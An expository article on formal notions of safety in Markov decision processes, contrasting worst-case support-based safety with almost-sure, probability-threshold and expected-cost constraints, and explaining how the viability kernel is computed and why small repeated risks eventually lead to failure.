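# Safety over every possible successor versus safety on average in Markov decision processes

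## Background: decisions under chance and four meanings of "safe"

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of a controller that makes a sequence of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step the controller sees the current state and picks an action, and the world then moves to a new state drawn from a probability distribution. Economists, ecologists and telecommunications engineers all use the model, mostly to find the way of choosing actions that earns the most reward. Often the controller must also avoid something, such as a collision or an overflowing tank. When outcomes depend on chance, "must avoid" can mean several things, and a controller that satisfies one meaning can fail another.

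Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, give an everyday example. An employee can drive to work, which takes 33 minutes on average but 71 in heavy traffic. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The train arrives within 40 minutes in 99% of cases, though one delay can follow another. If the boss cares about the average, the employee should drive. If the boss wants arrival within 40 minutes on at least 95% of mornings, the employee can take the train. If the employee would be fired for a single journey of more than 45 minutes, they should cycle. All three answers come from the same model with the same probabilities, and they differ because the boss's demand differs.

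### A delivery robot and a ledge

A smaller example makes the definitions easy to check by hand. A robot carries parcels from a depot and can take either a short route along a ledge or a long, harmless route through a corridor. On the ledge, the robot has one chance in a thousand of falling, and nobody can retrieve it if it falls.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
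| Depot | short | Ledge (1) | 2 |
| Depot | long | Corridor (1) | 1 |
| Corridor | return | Depot (1) | 0 |
| Ledge | cross | Depot (0.999), Fall (0.001) | 0 |
| Fall | stay | Fall (1) | 0 |

The robot collects its reward on leaving Depot, so a trip that ends in a fall still earns 2.

A *state* must include everything about the present that affects the future. The robot's position is enough here because the risk of crossing the ledge stays the same however many times the robot has crossed it. An *action* is something the controller can choose in a given state. At Depot the controller can choose short or long, and in every other state it has only one action. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. For example, $P(\text{Fall} \mid \text{Ledge}, \text{cross}) = 0.001$. For each state and action,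 the probabilities of all possible next states add up to one. An MDP is finite when it has finitely many states and actions, as this one does.

A *policy*, usually written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. Randour and colleagues define it as a function that takes the whole history so far and returns a probability distribution over the actions available now. This definition covers "always long", "toss a coin at Depot", and "take the short way unless the last trip was short", which the robot can follow only if it remembers its last trip. A policy that depends only on the current state is called memoryless.

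Following a policy from a starting state produces a *run*, a sequence of states and actions in which every transition has nonzero probability. A run can begin with Depot, short, Ledge, cross, Depot, long, Corridor, but not with Depot, long, Corridor, return, Fall, because the corridor never leads to Fall. A run is possible under a policy if the policy also gives nonzero probability to each action in the run. So a robot that takes the short way once in a million trips still has possible runs that pass over the ledge.

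The *successor support* of a state and action is the set of next states that can actually occur:

$$\mathrm{Post}(s,a) = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \,\}.$$

For the ledge, $\mathrm{Post}(\text{Ledge}, \text{cross}) = \{\text{Depot}, \text{Fall}\}$. The set would be the same if the chance of falling were 0.4 or one in a billion, because Post contains every outcome with positive probability. The smallest positive transition probability in the model, $p_{\min}$, is 0.001 in this example.

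The *safe set* contains the states in which no violation has occurred: Depot, Corridor and Ledge. All other states are *unsafe*, which in this example means only Fall. Fall is also *absorbing*, meaning that no action leads out of it. An unsafe state need not be absorbing, since a robot may stray into a restricted area and drive out again. Such cases will need some care when counting costs.

Ledge belongs to the safe set because a robot standing there has not fallen, even though its only available action risks a fall. Looking one step ahead is therefore not enough. From Depot, the short way leads with certainty to Ledge, a safe state, and the risk of a fall comes one step later. Any sensible requirement has to cover every step from the present one on, which is why so much of the theory concerns the viability kernel, the largest set of safe states from which some policy can stay inside the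 set whatever possible successor occurs.

### Four requirements

Write $U$ for the set of unsafe states and $s_t$ for the state at step $t$. *Support-based safety* is the requirement that

$$s_t \notin U \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ of every run that is possible under } \pi.$$

This means that no violation can happen. Equivalently, in every state the controller might reach, every action it might take must lead only to states in the safe set. Tsiokos (2026) adopts this rule in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a paper on what makes something an agent: a move is safe only if every successor with nonzero probability stays safe, regardless of expected values. Researchers who study games against chance use the word "surely" for the same idea. In *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018), a strategy wins surely when it succeeds on all paths.

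*Almost-sure safety* replaces the statement about runs with one about probability:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) = 0.$$

The matching term in *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) is "almost-sure winning", which means that the objective holds with probability one. The term includes "almost" because a sequence of events can be possible at every step and still have probability zero. For example, a fair coin could land heads on every toss forever, but the probability of this is zero. An almost-sure statement can ignore that sequence, even though a statement about every run must cover it.

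A *probability-threshold constraint* allows some risk. For a chosen number $\delta$ above zero,

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \le \delta.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this the joint chance constraint, its name in control theory, and states it for episodes of a fixed length. "Joint" means that one limit covers all the steps together, so a robot with $\delta = 0.001$ may run a total risk of at most one in a thousand over the whole episode. A separate limit of 0.001 on each step would be much looser.

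The *expected-cost constraint* needs one more ingredient, a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ that the modeller attaches to states and actions, and a limit $d$ on the average total:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes late costs count for less than early ones; with $\gamma = 1$ the sum is undiscounted. An MDP with constraints of this kind is a constrained MDP. The average covers all possible runs, so a run with a very large cost is acceptable if enough low-cost runs balance it. Much of the research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns its policy by trial and error, uses "safe" in this sense. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018), for example, calls a policy safe if it satisfies the limits on cumulative cost. Wachi and colleagues count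 this formulation among the most popular in the field and attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward. They also find six others in common use, so a reader learns little from being told only that an algorithm is safe.

### One crossing of the ledge

If the robot starts on Ledge and the process ends after its one action, support-based safety fails because Fall is in the successor support. Almost-sure safety also fails because the probability of a violation is 0.001, which is greater than zero. A probability threshold of $\delta = 0.01$ is met, but a threshold of $\delta = 0.0001$ is not.

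Whether a crossing meets the expected-cost constraint depends on the cost of a fall as well as its probability. If a lost robot costs its owner 20,000 euros, one crossing has an expected cost of 20 euros, which meets a limit of 50 euros but not a limit of 10.

If the owner fits a low rail that cuts the chance of a fall to one in a billion, the expected cost drops to two thousandths of a cent and crossing meets almost any threshold anyone would set, but support-based and almost-sure safety still fail. If instead the price of robots doubles, the expected cost doubles and the other three requirements are unaffected. Only a wall that makes the fall impossible, so that $\mathrm{Post}(\text{Ledge}, \text{cross}) = \{\text{Depot}\}$, guarantees all four requirements whatever the limits and prices.

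There is one choice of cost that brings probability and expectation together. Charge 1 at the moment the robot falls and nothing at any other time. The total cost $C$ of a run is then 1 if the robot falls at some point and 0 if it never does, and so, without discounting,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] = 1 \cdot \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{fall}) + 0 \cdot \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{no fall}) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{fall}).$$

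For the single crossing, both sides equal 0.001. The equality also holds for any number of crossings, because a robot that cannot come back from Fall can fall at most once. A limit of 0.01 on this expected cost is therefore a limit of 0.01 on the probability of falling.

The equation holds only if a fall incurs its cost once. Suppose the modeller instead assigns a cost of 1 to every step the robot spends in Fall, and the run continues until a fallen robot has been there for ten steps. The expected cost of the crossing is now $10 \times 0.001 = 0.01$, although the chance of a fall is still 0.001. This mistake is plausible because the standard "state constraint" in the survey by Wachi and colleagues assigns a cost to each step in an unsafe state. That makes sense if time spent there does further harm, but the total then doesn't measure the probability of a violation.

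Modellers have a couple of ways to ensure that a run incurs the cost only once. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, add a flag to the state that is 1 as long as the run has stayed safe and 0 afterwards, and multiply the cost by the flag. This works even when the controller can leave the unsafe states and enter them again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) instead splits failure into two states. A run passes through the first at most once, incurring a cost of 1, and then stays in the second forever at no cost.

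Discounting also breaks the equality. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 100 adds only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ to the total, so the expected discounted cost understates the probability of falling, especially when falls tend to come late. A policy can therefore meet a limit on expected discounted cost even though its probability of an accident is higher than that limit.

### Where the requirements come from

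Averaging comes from operations research, where MDPs took shape in the 1950s. The *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* credits Richard Bellman with the systematic study of dynamic programming, the method of solving such problems backwards from the end, but notes that several authors had used it in the 1940s and early 1950s. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs became the standard reference for problems with several costs, such as delays and losses in a communication network, where the controller minimises one expected cost and keeps the others under limits; Chow and colleagues build directly on it. The requirement that every outcome be acceptable comes from control engineering. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, contrasted their "worst case" approach with the usual "on the average" one. They assumed only that disturbances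 lie in given bounded sets, and treated Nature as an adversary who picks the worst of them. They had chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry in mind. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s on, studies how a system can remain within constraints on its state. Computer scientists who work on verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification, arrived at much the same requirement. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar (2012), in *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games*, describe the task as finding a control law that keeps every trace of the system good however the disturbances behave. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, considered how to keep a system inside a region forever, and remarked that with a probabilistic model one could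 ask for this with probability one. He left probabilities out of his own problem because he needed only the set of values that the disturbance can take.

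## Computing the safe states from the possible successors

In a finite MDP, a short calculation finds the states from which a controller can guarantee safety on every possible run, and the actions that keep it in those states. The calculation starts with the set of all safe states and removes each state that has no action certain to stay inside the set. Removing a state can leave others without such an action, so this step repeats until nothing changes. The remaining states form the viability kernel.

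### The removal rule

Write $S$ for the set of all states and $A(s)$ for the actions available in state $s$. For any set of states $K$, define

$$\mathcal{V}(K) = \{\, s \in K : s \notin U \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq K \ \text{for some}\ a \in A(s) \,\}.$$

The controller chooses the action, so one good action is enough, but all of that action's possible successors must lie in $K$ because the successor is random.

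The calculation starts with the safe set, $K_0 = S \setminus U$, and each round sets $K_{n+1} = \mathcal{V}(K_n)$. The set $K_n$ contains the states from which some policy is certain to avoid a violation now and for the next $n$ steps.

Since $\mathcal{V}$ never adds a state, any round that changes the set removes at least one state, and once a round changes nothing, no later round would either. A model with at least one unsafe state has at most $|S| - 1$ safe ones, so at most $|S| - 1$ rounds remove a state. One more round confirms that the set no longer changes, for a total of at most $|S|$ rounds.

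The final set $K$ is the greatest fixed point of $\mathcal{V}$, meaning that $\mathcal{V}(K) = K$ and $K$ contains every other set with this property. Enlarging a set never makes the condition harder to meet, so $W \subseteq K_n$ implies $\mathcal{V}(W) \subseteq \mathcal{V}(K_n)$. If $\mathcal{V}(W) = W$, then all states in $W$ are safe, so $W \subseteq K_0$. Applying $\mathcal{V}$ to both sides gives $W \subseteq K_1$, and repeating this step gives $W \subseteq K$. Tsiokos gives a version of this proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

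The greatest fixed point is the viability kernel because $\mathcal{V}(W) = W$ holds exactly when every state of $W$ is safe and has an action that is certain to keep the system in $W$. If some policy keeps the system safe on every possible run, the states the system might visit under that policy form such a set, so the rounds never remove any of them.

The argument needs the model to be finite. In an infinite model, a start state could have infinitely many actions, where action $n$ leads into a passage of $n$ safe rooms with a pit at the end. The controller can guarantee any finite number of safe steps by picking a long enough passage, so no round removes the start state. But every passage ends in the pit, so the controller eventually falls in whatever it picks. Bertsekas, who studied the same operator in *Infinite Time Reachability*, constructed examples of this mismatch and showed that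 a compactness condition, which finite models always meet, rules it out.

### Pseudocode and running time

```
K ← all safe states
repeat
    removed ← states s in K such that no action a in A(s)
              has Post(s, a) ⊆ K
    K ← K without removed
until removed is empty
for each s in K:
    allowed(s) ← actions a in A(s) with Post(s, a) ⊆ K
return K, allowed
```

Let $m$ be the number of transitions, meaning triples $(s, a, s')$ with $P(s' \mid s, a) > 0$. Each round checks each transition at most once, so the whole loop takes time $O(|S| \cdot m)$.

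Keeping a counter of the good actions left in each state removes the factor $|S|$ from the running time. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games (2021)* describes this method for games, and it carries over directly. When a state drops out, the method checks only the transitions that lead into it. The actions those transitions belong to are no longer good, and each action that was good until then lowers its state's counter by one. A state whose counter reaches zero drops out in turn. The method handles each transition once, so it takes time $O(m)$. With a million states, ten actions per state and five possible successors per action, there are 50 million transitions, and the simple loop might in the worst case go over all of them a million times.

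In their tutorial *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (2011), Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute the same set by starting with the states to avoid. They keep adding any state in which every action has at least one possible successor already in the collection, then return the complement.

The last lines of the pseudocode specify which actions the controller is allowed to take in each state of the kernel $K$. A policy that starts in $K$ is safe on every possible run exactly when it takes only allowed actions, because these keep it in $K$. Any other action, even if taken with a tiny probability, has a possible successor outside $K$, from which no policy can rule out a violation. Every state in $K$ has at least one allowed action, and the controller can choose among the allowed actions to earn the most reward. A shield, which filters a learning agent's actions,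 can use the same set of allowed actions.

### The ledge

For the delivery robot, $K_0$ contains Depot, Corridor and Ledge.

| Round | Set at the start | Removal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot, Corridor, Ledge | Ledge | Its only action can lead to Fall |
| 2 | Depot, Corridor | none | "Long" leads to Corridor, and "return" leads to Depot |

The kernel is Depot and Corridor. At Depot the only allowed action is "long", because "short" leads to Ledge, which the first round removed.

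The rule forbids "short" even though Ledge is a safe state, because the robot must also be able to stay safe after it arrives. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, 20 metres from a wall, has not crashed, but it needs about 48 metres to stop at a hard braking rate of 8 metres per second squared. *Beyond Basins of Attraction (2018)* also distinguishes between avoiding immediate failure and staying safe, since a system may be able to do the first and still be bound to fail within a finite time. The paper's procedure keeps a list of states and a list of state-action pairs and trims them in turn, so it produces both the kernel and the allowed actions.

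Changing the available actions in the example can change the kernel. If Ledge had a second action, "back", that led to Depot with certainty, Ledge would stay in the kernel and "short" would be allowed at Depot. Only "cross" would still be forbidden. If instead "long" were no longer available at Depot, round one would remove Ledge as before. Round two would remove Depot, whose only remaining action leads to Ledge, and round three would remove Corridor, whose only action leads to Depot. The kernel would then be empty and the fourth round would remove nothing, so this version would use all $|S| = 4$ rounds.

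No policy can rule out a violation from a state outside the kernel, but a violation isn't always certain. The car cannot avoid one, whereas a robot on Ledge has a 99.9% chance of reaching Depot, from which it can stay safe forever.

### Every possible run, and probability one

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure at all times with probability one. In a finite MDP, this is the same set that the removal rule gives, because a policy is safe on every possible run exactly when its probability of failure is zero.

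Suppose first that some possible run under a policy $\pi$ enters an unsafe state at step $t$. Cut the run off at that point. What is left is a finite history $s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t$, and its probability is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\, P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the history up to step $i$. Every factor is positive because the run is possible, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. All runs that begin with this history have already violated the requirement, so the probability of a violation is at least as large as the product. A single violating run is therefore enough to break almost-sure safety.

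For the other direction, suppose that no possible run enters an unsafe state. Then every finite history that ends in an unsafe state has probability zero. There are only countably many such histories, so their probabilities sum to zero, and the probability of a violation is zero.

Suppose a robot chooses the short way with probability one in a million at each visit to Depot. On its first trip, the history Depot, short, Ledge, cross, Fall has probability $10^{-6} \times 1 \times 1 \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}$. This is positive, so the policy fails both requirements.

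*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the cut-off argument in a couple of sentences. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) states a related result under a different condition. If there are countably many scenarios and each has positive probability, the kernel for confidence level one equals the worst-case kernel. Infinite sequences of coin tosses don't meet that condition, because there are uncountably many and each has probability zero. Cutting the run off avoids the problem, because every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

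In a finite MDP, no series of policies can push the risk arbitrarily close to zero from a state outside the kernel. If round $n$ removed the state, every action there has probability at least $p_{\min}$ of leading to a state that is unsafe or that an earlier round removed. Repeating the argument gives a probability of at least $p_{\min}^{\,n}$ of a violation within $n$ steps, under every policy. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes (2013)* records the general fact that, for safety in MDPs, winning on all runs, winning with probability one and winning with probability arbitrarily close to one are possible from the same starting states.

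### Only zero and nonzero matter

The removal rule uses the transition probabilities only through Post, so changing a positive probability to another positive value does not change the kernel or the allowed actions. By the equivalence just proved, it does not change almost-sure safety either, even though almost-sure safety is defined using probability.

Forejt and colleagues point out that a program can search a graph instead of doing numerical work, because it only needs to know which transitions are possible, and that settling these cases first reduces rounding errors in later calculations. The modeller also doesn't have to estimate how likely a rare accident is, only whether it can happen, although that is still hard to determine from data.

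The drawback is that a tiny risk can change the kernel abruptly. If the corridor has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal fall, round one removes both Ledge and Corridor, round two removes Depot, and no states remain. The long way is still a billion times safer per trip than the short way, but the rule rejects both because neither is certain to be safe. Tsiokos concedes that the support-based rule is conservative and that some applications may prefer a version sensitive to the size of the risk. That concession is unavoidable for models in which every action carries some remote danger, because the kernel is then empty and gives the controller no basis for choosing an action.

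Ignoring exact probabilities does help when nobody knows them exactly. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in a given set, and the analysis assumes the worst member. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute the states from which the environment can force a positive chance of reaching a given set of states. The procedure starts with that set and repeatedly adds any state in which, for every action, at least one permitted distribution gives positive probability to the states already collected. If it starts with the unsafe states, the states it never collects form the kernel. In effect, Post now includes every successor that at least one permitted distribution makes possible. For example, if the owner knows only that the chance of falling lies between 0 and 0.01, Fall counts as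 a possible successor, just as it would if the range were 0.001 to 0.01.

### An opponent who picks the successor

Since the size of a positive probability doesn't affect which states are safe, we can replace chance with an opponent. The controller picks an action, the opponent sees it and picks any state in $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$, and play continues from there. The controller loses if play ever enters an unsafe state. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds (2016)* treats it as well known that, for safety, the controller can win this game from exactly the states where it can be almost surely safe in the MDP.

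The rounds of the calculation give both players their strategies. Inside the kernel, the controller always takes an allowed action, so every successor the opponent can pick is also in the kernel. Outside the kernel, the opponent always moves to a state that is unsafe or that an earlier round removed. If round $n$ removed the current state, the opponent wins within $n$ moves. On Ledge, the robot has to play "cross", and the opponent wins by picking Fall, even though its probability is only 0.001.

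The controller in this game gains nothing from memory, because whether an action is allowed depends only on the current state. It also gains nothing from choosing actions at random. Every action the policy might take must be allowed, so a random choice between an allowed action and a disallowed one is worse than the allowed action alone. A fixed rule that assigns one allowed action to each state of the kernel is therefore as safe as any policy can be.

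### Why goals are different

The picture of an opponent gives the wrong answer for goals, which require the system to eventually reach some target state.

Suppose a controller may toss a fair coin as often as it likes and succeeds once the coin lands heads. The probability of success within $n$ tosses is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

which tends to one, so the controller reaches its goal almost surely. An opponent who picks the outcome of each toss simply picks tails every time, and the controller never succeeds. In the MDP the goal is as good as certain, and in the game it is out of reach.

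Chatterjee and colleagues use a card game to make the same point. Someone removes one card from a standard deck of 52, and the player has to name it. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as many times as they like, but gets only one guess. The winning strategy is to keep looking until 51 different cards have turned up, which takes about 230 looks on average and succeeds with probability one. But a run in which the same card comes up forever is still possible, and in that run the player never guesses.

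The proof for safety does not work here because it relies on a run violating the requirement by some definite step, when its history up to then has positive probability. However many tosses land tails, the next may be heads, so only the infinite run of tails violates the requirement, and that run has probability zero.

*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes (2014)* notes that the states from which a controller can reach a target almost surely depend only on the supports, not on the exact probabilities, just as for safety. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability 1/1000 still lands heads eventually with probability one if it is tossed forever. But the controller has to use the supports differently to reach a target than to stay safe.

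The algorithms for the game and the MDP differ in what they require of an action's successors. In the game, a program collects winning states by starting from the target and adding any state that has an action whose successors *all* lie among the states collected so far. It never adds the state in which the controller tosses the coin, because tails leads back to that state, which is not in the collection. The procedure that Forejt and colleagues give for MDPs has two nested loops. The outer loop maintains a set of candidate states. The inner loop starts from the target and adds a state if it has an action whose successors are all candidates and *at least one* is already in the collection. Tossing the coin meets this condition, since tails leads to a candidate and heads leads to a state in the collection. When the inner loop ends, the outer loop discards the candidates that were not added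 and starts again.

The extra loop adds to the running time. According to *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems (2018)*, computing where a controller can reach a target against an opponent takes time $O(m)$ in a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, whereas the best bound then known for reaching it almost surely against chance was $O(\min(n^2, m^{1.5}))$. An engineer who wants a robot to avoid the pit and deliver its parcels can treat chance as an opponent when checking the first requirement, but not the second. Doing so for the second could wrongly reject states from which the robot can deliver its parcels, but it would not wrongly accept any, because a controller that can reach its target against every opponent can also reach it against chance.

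### A small experiment and its predecessors

In a January 2026 paper, Tsiokos calls the rule "robust support semantics" and uses the kernel to decide when something counts as an agent. On this view, an agent must be able to keep itself going, so if the kernel is empty, there is no agent. In the experiments, the agent moves around a ring in a small artificial world, and its actions draw on a budget. Noise can damage the agent, and a repair action undoes the damage. An action is available only if the budget covers it, so the operator has an added condition that the action keeping a state in $K$ must use no more than the budget recorded in that state.

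In one experiment, Tsiokos varied the probability of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the cost of repair from 0 to 7, using eight values of each. A state counted as safe if the agent had at least one unit of budget and no damage. Repair always worked when the agent could pay for it. Across the 64 combinations, the kernel ranged from 0 to 56 states. It was empty where the agent could not guarantee that it could afford the repairs it needed.

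Tsiokos describes the outcome as a collapse that sets in as noise and repair cost increase. The effect of repair cost fits the rule, since agents with small budgets can't use the repair action when its cost is higher. The claim about noise needs correcting, because damage probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 produce the same possible successors and so must produce the same kernel at any given repair cost. Increasing noise can change the kernel only once, between zero and the first positive value. Any more gradual effect of noise has to come from the experiment's other quantity, which measures how much the agent's choices influence its later position and does depend on the probabilities. Tsiokos presents the ring world as a minimal demonstration and does not claim that it captures real organisms, and a grid of 64 toy models could hardly support a broader claim.

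Tsiokos takes the kernel from Aubin's 1991 book on viability theory, but the operator is older. It appears in the 1972 paper in which Bertsekas extended the finite-time results of Bertsekas and Rhodes to infinite time. There, the operator keeps a state if some control returns the system to the set for every possible disturbance, so it is $\mathcal{V}$ with disturbances in place of random successors. Bertsekas also observed that the method produces a collection of control laws, from which the engineer can select one with other desirable features.

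Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the recursion when the transition probabilities are unknown and the only evidence is a fixed set of recorded transitions. In each round they train a neural network to recognise the states from which a recorded action led, without a violation, into the previous round's set. On 17 simulated robotics and driving tasks, the resulting controller met the limit on average cost in every task and had the lowest average cost of the methods they compared. Their proof that the learned sets contain only states in the true sets assumes deterministic transitions and bounded errors in the networks. They also note that a later round can remove a wrongly kept state but cannot restore a wrongly removed one, whose loss can cause the removal of other states that relied on it.

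## Why a small risk at every step ends in failure

To be still standing after $N$ crossings of the ledge, the delivery robot has to survive a risk of 0.001 every time, so its chance of having fallen by then is

$$1 - 0.999^N.$$

The chance that the robot has fallen is 9.5% after 100 crossings, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. It passes 50% at the 693rd crossing. With the low rail, which leaves a risk of one in a billion per crossing, it takes 693 million crossings to reach 50%, but the chance of a fall still tends to one.

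This robot could have taken the corridor. In some models there is no safe alternative, and every policy eventually fails, even if the danger arises only every few steps.

### When the kernel is empty

If the viability kernel is empty, no policy can guarantee safety, and in a finite MDP, every policy eventually leads to a violation with probability one.

Let $n$ be the number of safe states. If the kernel is empty, its calculation removed all of them within the first $n$ rounds. A state that round $j$ removed carries, as before, a risk of at least $p_{\min}^{\,j}$ of a violation within $j$ steps. Since $j \le n$, this gives, from every safe state and under every policy $\pi$,

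$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{violation within } n \text{ steps}) \ \ge\ p_{\min}^{\,n}.$$

If the system survives the first $n$ steps, it is again in some safe state, and the same bound applies to the next $n$. Therefore

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{no violation in } kn \text{ steps}) \ \le\ (1 - p_{\min}^{\,n})^k,$$

which tends to zero as $k$ grows.

The bound shows what happens in the limit but can greatly underestimate how fast it happens. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't have the action "long", so it must use the ledge on every trip. There are three safe states, so the bound gives a risk of $0.001^3$, or one in a billion, for every three steps. The real risk is one in a thousand for every two steps. Going by the bound alone, the robot might need two billion steps before its chance of survival drops to a half, but it actually needs about 1,400.

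Some systems last as long as the bound permits. For example, a plant might fail only if three safeguards fail in three consecutive steps, each with probability 0.001, and start over whenever one holds. This plant also has three safe states and an empty kernel, and it runs for about a billion steps on average.

*Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) gives a bound closer to the real risk for systems without a controller. Let $m$ be the shortest horizon over which no starting state is certain to survive, and let $\rho$ be the chance of surviving $m$ steps from the best starting state. The probability of surviving $t$ steps is then at most $\rho^{\lfloor t/m \rfloor}$. For the robot without "long", $m = 3$ and $\rho = 0.999$, so the chance of survival falls below a half by step 2,079 at the latest. *Quantitative model-checking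 of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) extends the result to systems with a controller by letting $\rho$ be the best chance that any policy can achieve.

When every policy has a zero chance of lasting forever, that chance is useless for choosing between them. The speed of the decline is more informative, and Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, build a safety measure on it. For a fixed policy, and under conditions that they expect realistic robots usually to meet, the chance of surviving $t$ steps from state $s$ comes close to

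$$c\,\phi(s)\,\gamma^t.$$

$\gamma$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the safe states. It describes the policy as a whole, while $\phi(s)$ compares starting states. If a robot always takes the ledge, its chance of survival is multiplied by 0.999 every two steps, so its $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{0.999}$, or about 0.9995. Fitting the rail brings $\gamma$ to within a billionth of one, though the robot still falls eventually.

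### Lasting survival means reaching the kernel

If the kernel is not empty, a system that starts outside it may still survive forever. Its best chance of doing so equals its best chance of reaching the kernel without a violation on the way.

One half of this is easy to show. A controller can follow the policy most likely to reach the kernel and take only allowed actions once it is there. Its probability of surviving is therefore at least its probability of reaching the kernel.

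The other half reuses the argument for the empty kernel. Let $r$ be the number of safe states outside the kernel. The calculation removed each of them in one of its first $r$ rounds, so from any of them a violation follows within $r$ steps with probability at least $p_{\min}^{\,r}$. The probability of spending $kr$ steps among these states is therefore at most $(1 - p_{\min}^{\,r})^k$, and the probability of staying there forever is zero. Every surviving run therefore enters the kernel at some point, except for a set of runs with total probability zero. Under any policy, the probability of survival is thus at most the probability of reaching the kernel.

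As a result, the action with the smallest immediate risk can be the worst one. Suppose a robot on Ledge may also wait, with a one-in-a-million chance at each step that a gust knocks it off. Over a single step, waiting is a thousand times less risky than crossing. But a robot that waits forever falls with probability one, while one that crosses and then keeps to the corridor has a 99.9% chance of never falling. The cumulative risk of waiting matches the risk of crossing after about 1,000 steps, so a robot that would otherwise wait longer than that is safer crossing at once.

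The result also means that if the kernel of a finite MDP contains any states, the best chance of lasting safety from each of them is one. If the kernel is empty, the best chance is zero from every state. The best-placed state therefore never has an intermediate chance, such as 70%.

A very small change to a model can therefore move the best chance of staying safe forever from one to zero. Tkachev and Abate show this by adding to every transition a probability $\delta$ of a random jump that may land outside the safe set. This changes the one-step behaviour by at most $2\delta$ in their measure, yet the chance of staying safe forever drops to zero from every state, however small $\delta$ is. An engineer who replaces a complicated model with a simpler one that is nearly exact at each step can thus get a completely wrong answer about safety over unlimited time.

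### Continuous states

When the state space is continuous, there may be no smallest nonzero probability, so a proof that multiplies $p_{\min}$ by itself no longer works. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a corresponding result for this case using a different method.

In this setting, the system moves from state $x$ to state $f(x,d)$, where $f$ is a known continuous function and $d$ is a random disturbance. Any controller is already part of $f$, so there is no separate control input. The disturbances are independent draws from a single distribution. The engineer doesn't need to know this distribution, only the set $D$ of possible disturbances. This set must be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its boundary, which excludes Gaussian noise. The distribution must also have full support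 on $D$, meaning that disturbances close to any point of $D$ have positive probability. The safe set $X$ is also compact.

Under these assumptions, some state has a positive chance of staying in $X$ forever exactly when $X$ contains a nonempty compact *robust invariant set*. A set $I$ is robust invariant if $f(x,d)$ lies in $I$ for every $x$ in $I$ and every $d$ in $D$. This is the same condition that the viability kernel meets, except that there is no action to choose.

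If such a set exists, a system that starts in it never leaves $X$. For the converse, let $V(x)$ be the probability of staying in $X$ forever from $x$, and suppose it is positive somewhere. By compactness and continuity, $V$ has a largest value $M > 0$. Let $I$ be the set of states where $V$ equals $M$. From a state in $I$, the next value of $V$ averages $M$ and never exceeds $M$, so it equals $M$ with probability one. The system therefore stays in $I$, and hence in $X$, forever with probability one, so $M = 1$.

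The first part showed that the system stays in $I$ with probability one at each step. We still have to show that it stays in $I$ under every disturbance in $D$. Suppose some disturbance in $D$ took the system from a state in $I$ to a point outside. Because $f$ is continuous and $I$ is closed, all sufficiently close disturbances would also take it outside. Together, these disturbances have positive probability because the distribution has full support on $D$, which contradicts the first part.

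Wu and colleagues credit the first part to Tkachev and Abate, and Tkachev and colleagues had already proved a version for systems with a controller. The second part is useful in practice because, even when the distribution is unknown, an engineer can look for a robust invariant set using only $f$ and $D$.

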